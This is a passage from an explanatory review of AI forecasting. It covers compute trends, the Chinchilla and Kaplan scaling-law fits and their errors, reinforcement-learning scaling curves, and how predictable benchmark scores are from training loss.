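Cotra had said this was the input she had studied least. She relied mainly on an OpenAI study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet at classifying images. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of about 70% a year. She then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers could improve directly on an image benchmark but could not yet train a human-level system and measure how much compute it took. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been much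 too low.

The same study contained hints of faster progress. OpenAI reported that a new translation model had beaten a three-year-old one with 61 times less training compute, which means the compute needed fell almost fourfold each year. AlphaZero had matched AlphaGo Zero with eight times less compute after one year. Cotra had reason to prefer the AlexNet figure, because it covered a longer period and the faster examples might have been exceptional. But later research found that measured progress varies tenfold between tasks and is fastest on hard ones, where researchers still have a lot to improve.

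Changing the inputs moves the final date by more than a decade. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, the forecast for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Hadshar did a similar exercise with another Epoch AI model, which predicts when AI will make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's default inputs, 2052 with the tournament experts' inputs, and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The growth rate of spending made the most difference.

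None of this shows that 2030 is right. Nobody can check the final dates yet, and the "later data" on algorithms is also an uncertain estimate. In one analysis, Epoch AI's confidence interval for algorithmic progress runs from two to six times a year. Cotra's model also treated important inputs as single numbers instead of distributions. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many people now expect.

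### Chip orders, buildings and budgets

Near-term compute should be easier to forecast than near-term benchmark scores, because companies have to order chips and build data centres long before they can use them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Forecasters can therefore estimate next year's computing power from what is under construction now. They have no equivalent for benchmarks, because they can't observe new training methods being developed.

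In December 2025, Lee (2025) forecast in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by the end of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 would be able to do more than twice as many such runs a month as the largest site could at the time. By November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest known data centre, with computing power equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips. Lee also expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

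Construction plans can slip, but they limit how wrong a one-year forecast is likely to be. They help much less with forecasts beyond the period they cover. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that growth has since slowed to about 2.5 times a year. Someone who extended the 2023 rate for two more years would have predicted a 36-fold increase in the computing power added each quarter, but the actual increase was about sixfold.

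Budgets also give forecasters advance notice of growth in compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending can't keep growing this fast for long, and forecasters can roughly estimate the limits, although the estimates made in 2022 were much too low.

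Two limits may matter soon. The first is the length of training runs, which has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year and contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. It expects runs to reach that length around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then slow from five times a year to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

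The other limit is the world's supply of chips. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. This can continue for a while because the leading labs still use only part of the world's AI compute. Once they use most of it, Epoch AI expects the growth of their compute to depend on total chip production. Speeding up production would be very expensive, as companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

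### When nobody publishes the number

A forecast of training compute is only useful if someone can later find out how much compute was used, and this is getting harder. Among the leading labs, only OpenAI has disclosed its total computing capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 as the equivalent of 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100s. The estimate is uncertain partly because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and everything else.

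Compute estimates for individual training runs can be even less certain. Epoch AI searched for models that might have used more than 10^25 operations by looking for benchmark scores that matched those of models known to have used that much. Where developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate, it estimated compute indirectly. This is reasonable, but it makes the compute record partly dependent on benchmark scores. If a lab found a way to get the same score with a third of the compute, outsiders might overestimate how much it had used.

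Dashboards can make these guesses look more certain than they are. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts the largest training run known in each month and warns that recent and undisclosed figures may change. A forecast judged correct when its question resolves could therefore be wrong under the revised figures a year later.

### What the largest run leaves out

Training compute has also become a less complete measure of the effort that goes into a model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how labs shifted compute from ever larger initial training runs to experiments with training methods, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success), and inference (running the finished model). Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, says a lab wants to be sure its algorithm is right before it pays for a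 large run.

Final training runs may account for only a small share of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2025, roughly half went to inference and half to research and training. In 2024, most of the compute for research and training went to experiments rather than final training runs. So OpenAI's compute could grow rapidly without producing a record-breaking run, and the largest known run could stay the same size while models improved.

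xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Someone who had correctly predicted which company would do the largest training run of 2025, and how many operations it would use, would still not have known which model would be best.

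## How accurately can a model's training loss be predicted?

The best published forecasts of training loss have been within 1% of the outcome, and one was within 0.2%. Percentage errors in loss are deceptively small, though, so they can't be compared directly with the errors in forecasts of benchmarks or compute.

### The formula and an example

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted their final losses to a formula that is still the most popular of its kind:

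L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited training. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

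Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from small training runs, then put in the N and D of a larger model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the formula to 240 of the same runs and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The largest models in those runs had about 16 billion parameters, and none trained on much more than 500 billion tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives

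L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, would need about 100 times the compute. Its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.037 + 0.032, or 1.89, which is only 4% lower.

On this curve, a lab at Chinchilla's scale would need about twice the compute to lower the loss by 1%, and about 15% more to lower it by 0.2%. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 1% error equals five or six months of growth, and a 0.2% error about one month.

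### GPT-4

In the best-known loss forecast, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data.

OpenAI reported that it forecast GPT-4's loss with "high accuracy", and its chart shows GPT-4 close to the fitted line, but it did not give the error as a number. It also did not disclose the model's size, data or compute, so outsiders can't repeat the forecast or work out how much compute the error corresponds to.

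The forecast tested OpenAI's engineering as well as its formula. A training run of GPT-4's size is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so the company had developed training methods that behave predictably as models grow. A lab with less consistent methods might not get such a smooth curve.

### Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws disagreed

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that many labs used to decide how large to make their models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2, a result known as the Chinchilla law. For 1,000 times the compute, the recommended model is about 170 times larger under Kaplan's law and about 32 times larger under the Chinchilla law.

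DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. Labs that followed Kaplan's law had been making their models too large and training them on too little data.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model and is usually lowered gradually during a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule, planned for about 130 billion tokens, for every model and estimated the results of shorter training from losses partway through. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the losses were worse than in a run planned to stop there, which made extra data look less useful than it was. Kaplan's team also relied on smaller models, many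 with under 100 million parameters, and the relationship bends slightly as models grow.

Later researchers found less obvious causes of the disagreement. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan's team left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, along with the compute they use, while Hoffmann's team counted everything. These parameters can be a substantial share of a small model, though not of a large one, so leaving them out changes the slope of the curve. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) nearly reproduces Kaplan's law by copying its learning-rate schedule, including a long warm-up, and leaving the model's last layer out of the parameter count. Kaplan's result was therefore roughly right for his team's setup, but it did not apply to the larger models that other labs later built.

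### What was wrong with the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla paper also contained an error. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best balance between model size and training data. Two implied about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used to train Chinchilla. The third, which used the formula above, implied about 70.

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data by reading the colours of the points in one of the original paper's charts. Their refitted formula also gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The original team had averaged the fitting errors across runs instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the software stopped before it found the best fit. The original paper had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset.

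The same software problem made the results look far too certain. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the original team had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), which reanalyses the same chart, finds that the range should have been more than 40 times wider. It also confirms the original paper's main conclusion, that model size and data should grow together.

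These mistakes matter more for forecasting than for choosing a model's size. For Chinchilla, the original fit gives a loss of 1.92 even without the rounding, while the corrected fit gives 1.97. The difference is less than 3%, but under the corrected fit a lab would need about ten times Chinchilla's compute to reach 1.92.

### Different curves can fit the same runs

Even a careful fit can leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for versions of the formula that fitted each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the version the standard procedure produces. They then extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the dataset, the highest and lowest curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

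These are the extremes, so most forecasts would be closer together. Some of the spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit, but better fitting does not always remove it. In an artificial example, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

The choice of formula adds further uncertainty. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) describes a test on Pythia, a family of open language models, in which a formula without the constant E predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that does not simply add the effects of model size and data. At the scale of the largest current models, its recommended number of tokens per parameter differs from the Chinchilla formula's by a factor of 100.

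### Recent tests of loss forecasts

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, trained models with up to two billion parameters, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs that used less compute, and used it to predict the loss of the runs that used more. The formula worked well up to about 20 times the compute of the fitted runs, but much less well at 100 times and beyond. They got better predictions by simulating a simplified version of the training process, which also accounts for how much data the model processes at each step.

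Marin's long-range forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series was much more accurate. The model has 25 billion parameters and was trained with 10^23 operations, and Marin predicted its final loss to within 0.2% from runs that used 300 times less compute.

Other researchers have tested less familiar conditions. *InfoLaw* (2026) covers models trained on new mixtures of data, and *Predict before you train* (2026) covers models of particle collisions instead of language. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) covers training on the same text many times, which labs may have to do if they run out of new text.

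| What researchers predicted | Typical error in loss |
|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model, 300 times more compute | Under 0.2% |
| Models with up to 7 billion parameters, new data mixtures | 0.15% (largest error 0.96%) |
| Five particle-physics models | 0.26% (largest error 0.66%) |
| 24 models with over 4 billion parameters, from smaller ones | 0.8% or 1.3%, depending on the formula |
| Models 2 to 20 times larger, text repeated up to 64 times | About 8% |
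| Up to 1,000 times more compute, Chinchilla formula | About 9% |
| The same runs, simulated training | About 2.5% |

(The fourth row is from *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*. The last two are conversions of Li and Maddison's error measure, assuming they used the same settings as the Chinchilla paper.)

Marin's result is the most convincing because Marin published the forecast in advance. Researchers who hold back some of their own finished runs to test a formula can keep adjusting it until it predicts those runs well, and they are less likely to publish a failure. But Marin's success at 300 times the compute is only one result and could have been partly luck.

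Marin has since registered a second forecast. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) says the team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The actual loss was reportedly lower, but the size of the forecasting error is unknown.

Loss forecasts seem to be wrong in both directions. Formulas without the constant E predict too much improvement, while the Chinchilla formula predicted too little at the largest scale tested in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026). Benchmark forecasters, by contrast, have mostly expected too little progress.

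### Predicting the returns to reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for loss describe only the initial training on text. The results of the reinforcement learning that follows are harder to forecast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) was the first large study of this problem and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

They mostly trained models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

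R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

R is the pass rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and R_max is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited training. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and s controls how steep the curve is. If s is 2, close to the value in one of their fits, the model has made 80% of its gain by the time compute reaches 2M and 94% by 4M.

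Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an eight-billion-parameter model and predicted its pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the pass rate up to 45,000. The actual pass rates followed the predicted curves closely. Based on three repeated runs of a smaller experiment, the uncertainty in the ceiling was about two percentage points.

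This is a good result, but the forecasts extrapolated by a factor of only two or three, compared with 300 for Marin's. They also used the beginning of a run to predict the rest of it, rather than using smaller models to predict a larger one. This leaves little to predict if most of the S-curve is already visible. Some of the training methods tested also became unstable in longer runs, so the forecasts are reliable only for methods that remain stable.

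*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports similar limits. Forecasts up to twice the compute were very reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning. The paper also compares the S-curve with a formula in which scores rise by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the observed scores almost perfectly, but their forecasts would eventually be very different because only the S-curve levels off. Most academic researchers can't afford runs long enough to show which is right.

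### What a loss forecast holds fixed

The models in Marin's *About Delphi* follow a fixed recipe, sharing an architecture, a way of splitting text into tokens, an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and rules for setting the learning rate at each size. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that changing the data or the way a lab optimises its models can change the scaling curve.

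Even a minor technical change can affect the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues made the calculations in the model's last layer more precise, the ceiling in one of their experiments rose from 52% to 61%. This 9-point increase is more than four times the margin of error they found between repeated runs.

The effect of training data is less clear. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for Gopher's compute budget, the Chinchilla paper's results imply an ideal model size of 40 billion parameters on one dataset and 73 billion on another. But the first figure comes from the formula with the faulty fit and the second from a different method, so the data may not explain the gap. When the Chinchilla team applied one method to both web text and code, they got similar results.

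A forecast for the whole field has to allow for changes like these. The later estimates used to check Cotra's model suggest that better algorithms make training about three times more efficient each year. If so, a curve fitted two years ago overestimates the compute now needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about nine. At Chinchilla's scale, its predicted loss would be 2% to 3% too high, more than ten times Marin's error.

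Outsiders can also rarely check forecasts of loss for the most advanced models, because labs rarely publish those losses. The published figures can be hard to compare, since loss depends on the test text and on how the model splits it into tokens. For example, OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on private code, so nobody outside the company can test another model on the same text. Outsiders can check Marin's forecasts, but those were for runs that used about 5,000 times less compute than Grok 4.

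## Does a predicted loss give a predicted benchmark score?

A lab that can forecast its next model's loss to within 1% may still not know how the model will do on a particular test. Researchers predicting benchmark scores from loss have come within two percentage points on some benchmarks and missed badly on others. Their predictions are most accurate for averages over many tasks, and for tasks where small models already do better than chance.

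### The two-step method

Researchers usually predict a planned model's loss from its size and data, then predict its benchmark score from that loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this method to forecast how two open models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight multiple-choice tests. They trained 16 much smaller models on the same mixture of data, using less than 1% of the compute of the two large ones.

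They did not use the ordinary loss on web text. For each test, they measured a "task loss", which is −ln(p) for the text of the correct answer, divided by its length. In the first step, they fitted these losses to the Chinchilla formula. In the second, they fitted an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the task loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, and a + b is the curve's maximum score. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and a + b, and k controls how steep the curve is.

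Suppose b is 25%, a is 75%, L₀ is 1.0 and k is 10. As the loss falls from 1.5 to 1.3, accuracy rises only from 25.5% to 28.6%. As it falls from 1.1 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 45% to 80%. If all of a lab's small models have losses above 1.3, the lab has very little evidence about where the steep part begins. Small errors in the predicted loss also matter more on the steep part. If the lab predicts a loss of 1.00 and the model reaches 0.98, the score will be almost 4 points higher than predicted.

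With both steps combined, Bhagia and colleagues' predictions missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 points for the larger. On four of the eight tests, including MMLU, the predictions were within 2 points for both models. This is a good result, since the target models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest of the small models. When they predicted accuracy from model size and data in a single step, their average error was over 30 points.

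They could also partly tell in advance which forecasts would be less reliable. The more a small model's task loss on a test fluctuated across the last ten copies saved during training, the less accurately the fitted curve converted the 7-billion-parameter model's loss on that test into a score. The correlation between fluctuation and error was 0.82 across ten tests.

A close accuracy forecast does not prove that both steps worked. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that the researchers left out of their main results because it was noisy, the loss forecast for the smaller target was off by 11.4%, but the accuracy forecast was off by only 1.8% because the errors in the two steps largely cancelled out.

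### GPT-4 and Llama 3

When OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, the benchmark of short programming problems, it skipped the loss step. It fitted pass rates directly to training compute, C, with the formula

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before training finished.

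OpenAI published a chart for only the third-easiest group of problems, and it shows GPT-4 close to the predicted curve. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. It did not give numerical errors for these forecasts or for its loss forecast.

OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval problems, and even a perfect forecast of that average would not give the HumanEval score. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 30%. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. That excludes the problems that small models cannot solve at all, where a new ability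 would appear. GPT-4 scored 67% on the whole benchmark, and OpenAI published no forecast of that figure.

The company also gave an example of a trend that would have misled forecasters. In a task called "hindsight neglect", models judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

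Meta used the two-step method to forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the small models used to predict loss from compute were trained with at most 10^22 operations, and the large model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25, or 3,800 times as many. To predict accuracy from loss, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The second step therefore required much less extrapolation than the first.

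Meta describes the forecast as "quite accurate" and says it slightly underestimated the score. But the ARC-Challenge score was easy to predict, because near the top of an S-curve even a poor loss forecast gives almost the right score. After fine-tuning, the largest model scored 96.9% and the next largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored 94.8%. Meta showed the forecast for this benchmark only, so it is unclear how well the method would have worked on harder ones, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the largest model scored 51.1%.

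### One pooled score or many separate tasks

The best test of whether broader measures are easier to predict is to apply one method to both a pooled score and the separate tasks. David Owen (2024) of Epoch AI did this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, using models with eleven architectures and training compute spanning five orders of magnitude. He fitted scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and predicted the scores of models with ten times more compute than those in the fit.

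His average error was 6 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a pooled score for 23 of the more difficult tasks, and 18 points on individual BIG-Bench tasks. The forecasts for individual tasks were still much better than chance.

The threefold difference would be larger if the errors on different tasks were unrelated. Averaging 23 tasks would then divide the error by the square root of 23, about 4.8, and leave less than 4 points. If we treat the average errors like standard deviations, about 93% of the variance in the single-task errors is specific to each task and 7% is shared. The shared part amounts to an error of almost 5 points, which pooling more tasks would not remove. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the individual tasks were typical of the 23 in the pooled score.

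Six points is also not a tiny error for a tenfold increase in compute, which is about 17 months of growth. The AI Digest respondents, who forecast a year ahead, missed by an average of 10 points on the four benchmarks scored as percentages, though the figures are not directly comparable because they were predicting the whole field. But Owen's single-task error suggests that a model's score on one test is not easy to predict from its compute alone.

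Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found a much larger gap. They predicted the error rates of models with 6.9 billion parameters from smaller models that together used about a twentieth of the compute. They repeated the test with three sets of training data.

| Training data | Average over 17 tasks | Four individual tasks |
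|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 15% to 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% to 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 2% to 82% |

(The figures show how far the predicted error rate was from the actual one, as a share of the actual one.)

On average, the single-task forecasts were off by 27% and the pooled forecasts by 1%. Pooling 17 tasks with unrelated errors would reduce the error only about fourfold, so the pooled forecasts were probably accurate partly by luck. They were also fragile, since the 0.05% error rose to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the largest of the small models out of the fit. The researchers chose the 17 tasks because a small model had beaten random guessing on each by at least 10 points, which excluded the tasks where small models' scores are least informative.

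A lab cannot use a pooled forecast to predict whether its next model will be able to do a particular task. If a model gains 20 points on one task and loses 20 on another, the average stays the same.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

Some of the hardest scores to predict stay near zero, or near chance, in small models and then rise quickly in larger ones. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and small ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the small models.

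Their examples included three-digit addition and subtraction. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family got almost every problem wrong until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their scores rose sharply. Scores in Google's LaMDA family rose sharply at about 10^23. On MMLU, models trained with 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

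GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. This misled its developers, who suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat guessing with a design broadly similar to GPT-3's and about eight times more compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task needs L steps, each has a probability p of being right, and the model gets credit only if all of them are right, then its score is about

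p^L

This assumes that an error in one step does not make errors in the others more likely. For a ten-step answer, the formula gives the following scores.

| Accuracy per step | Share of whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The score rises from about 11% to about 60% as the accuracy per step rises gradually from 80% to 95%. On a test of 100 questions, models with per-step accuracies of 30% and 50% would both probably score zero, so a researcher would see no progress between them.

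Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more problems, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

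Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was improving in small models while the scores stayed flat. But they did not think all-or-nothing scoring could fully explain the jumps, because some appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose a category, with no intermediate steps to get wrong.

Knowing that per-step accuracy rises smoothly helps forecasters, but the score for the whole task still jumps. That score matters because someone who uses a model to write a program usually cares whether the whole program works. A forecaster can predict the per-step accuracy and convert it to a score, but the conversion magnifies any error. On a ten-step task, if she predicts 93% per step and the model achieves 95%, she will expect a score of 48% and see 60%.

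### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps in benchmark scores that remained under better scoring methods. They trained three models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, and tested them throughout training on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

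On eight of the question sets, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, all the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Du and colleagues scored MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese set of exam questions, again with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. Both showed a threshold at the same place. (The Brier score also improved somewhat before it, but a model can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without knowing more of the right ones.)

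The two-step method is therefore still partly useful. Once researchers know the threshold, they can predict when a larger model will pass it, because they can predict loss. But they learn where the threshold is only after some model has crossed it, so the method gives little warning of an ability that no model has yet shown. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to Du and colleagues' training data and way of splitting text into tokens.

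Chance may explain other jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models on tasks such as addition, changing only the random seeds that set the starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that could handle longer problems than those in training and one that mostly could not. A researcher who trains one model of each size might therefore see a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. This is especially a problem for the largest models, because labs rarely train one twice.

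The dispute has narrowed since 2023. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures, in losses on individual examples, and inside models during a single training run.

### Probability that moves between wrong answers

Another reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss is that they depend partly on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. The loss on a question depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

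*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question with four options, where the model puts a probability of 0.4 on the correct one. The model answers correctly if it gives each wrong option 0.2 and incorrectly if it puts the remaining 0.6 on one wrong option, but the loss is the same in both cases.

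Training that lowers a model's loss on a question can even make it answer wrongly. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the correct answer and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 to the wrong ones. It answers correctly, with a loss of 1.20. A larger model assigns 0.40 to the correct answer but 0.45 to one of the wrong ones. Its loss is lower, at 0.92, but it answers incorrectly.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options, only about 40% of questions stayed above 0.75. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score did not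 restore it, because that score also depends on the wrong answers.

They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question. That may be difficult, because models that assign the same probability to the correct answer can differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they assign to the wrong ones. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler correction, a version of the task loss that takes wrong answers into account. Their forecasts improved on some tests, but the relative error on MMLU rose from about 1% to about 20%.

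Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts between wrong answers do not average out over a whole benchmark. Bhagia and colleagues' MMLU forecasts suggest that this is not always a serious problem, at least when all the models are trained on the same data. Models of different sizes may then give similar probabilities to the same wrong answers, so the average score can follow a stable curve even if results on individual questions do not.

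### Why studies of predictability disagree

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports the most pessimistic result. It re-examined all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used and found only 18 (39%) where scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

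Lourie and colleagues sorted tasks by the shape of the relationship and did not measure forecast errors for each one, so their result does not mean that 61% of forecasts would fail. They also counted S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, whereas Bhagia and colleagues assumed an S-curve from the start and made good forecasts with it. The models Lourie and colleagues studied were small, and some tasks that showed no trend might show one in larger models.

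More recent studies report more optimistic results. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts scores directly from compute, without first predicting loss. If the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law, much like OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, on several popular benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues' single-step forecasts may have failed partly because this ratio varied widely across their models, from 20 tokens per parameter in some small models to almost 600 in one target model.

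*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learns from the training histories of open models. The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve, and it worked on model families that were not in its training data. It uses a model's accuracy earlier in training as well as its loss, so a lab could use it to predict how a run will continue but would have less data for a prediction before the run began.

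| Forecast | More compute than the models in the fit | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, part of HumanEval | 1,000 times or more | Not published |
| Llama 3, ARC-Challenge | 3,800 times | "Slightly" too low |
| Bhagia and colleagues, eight tests | About 80 and 200 times | 4 points |
| Owen, BIG-Bench Hard | 10 times | 6 points |
| Owen, individual BIG-Bench tasks | 10 times | 18 points |

Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of tasks. OpenAI, Gadre and colleagues, and Bhagia and colleagues all left out tasks that were too hard or too noisy for small models. This is sensible for a lab that wants to compare training methods reliably, but it makes benchmark scores in general look more predictable than they are. Scores on small tests are also harder to predict. Most versions of Bhagia and colleagues' method made poor predictions for OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions.

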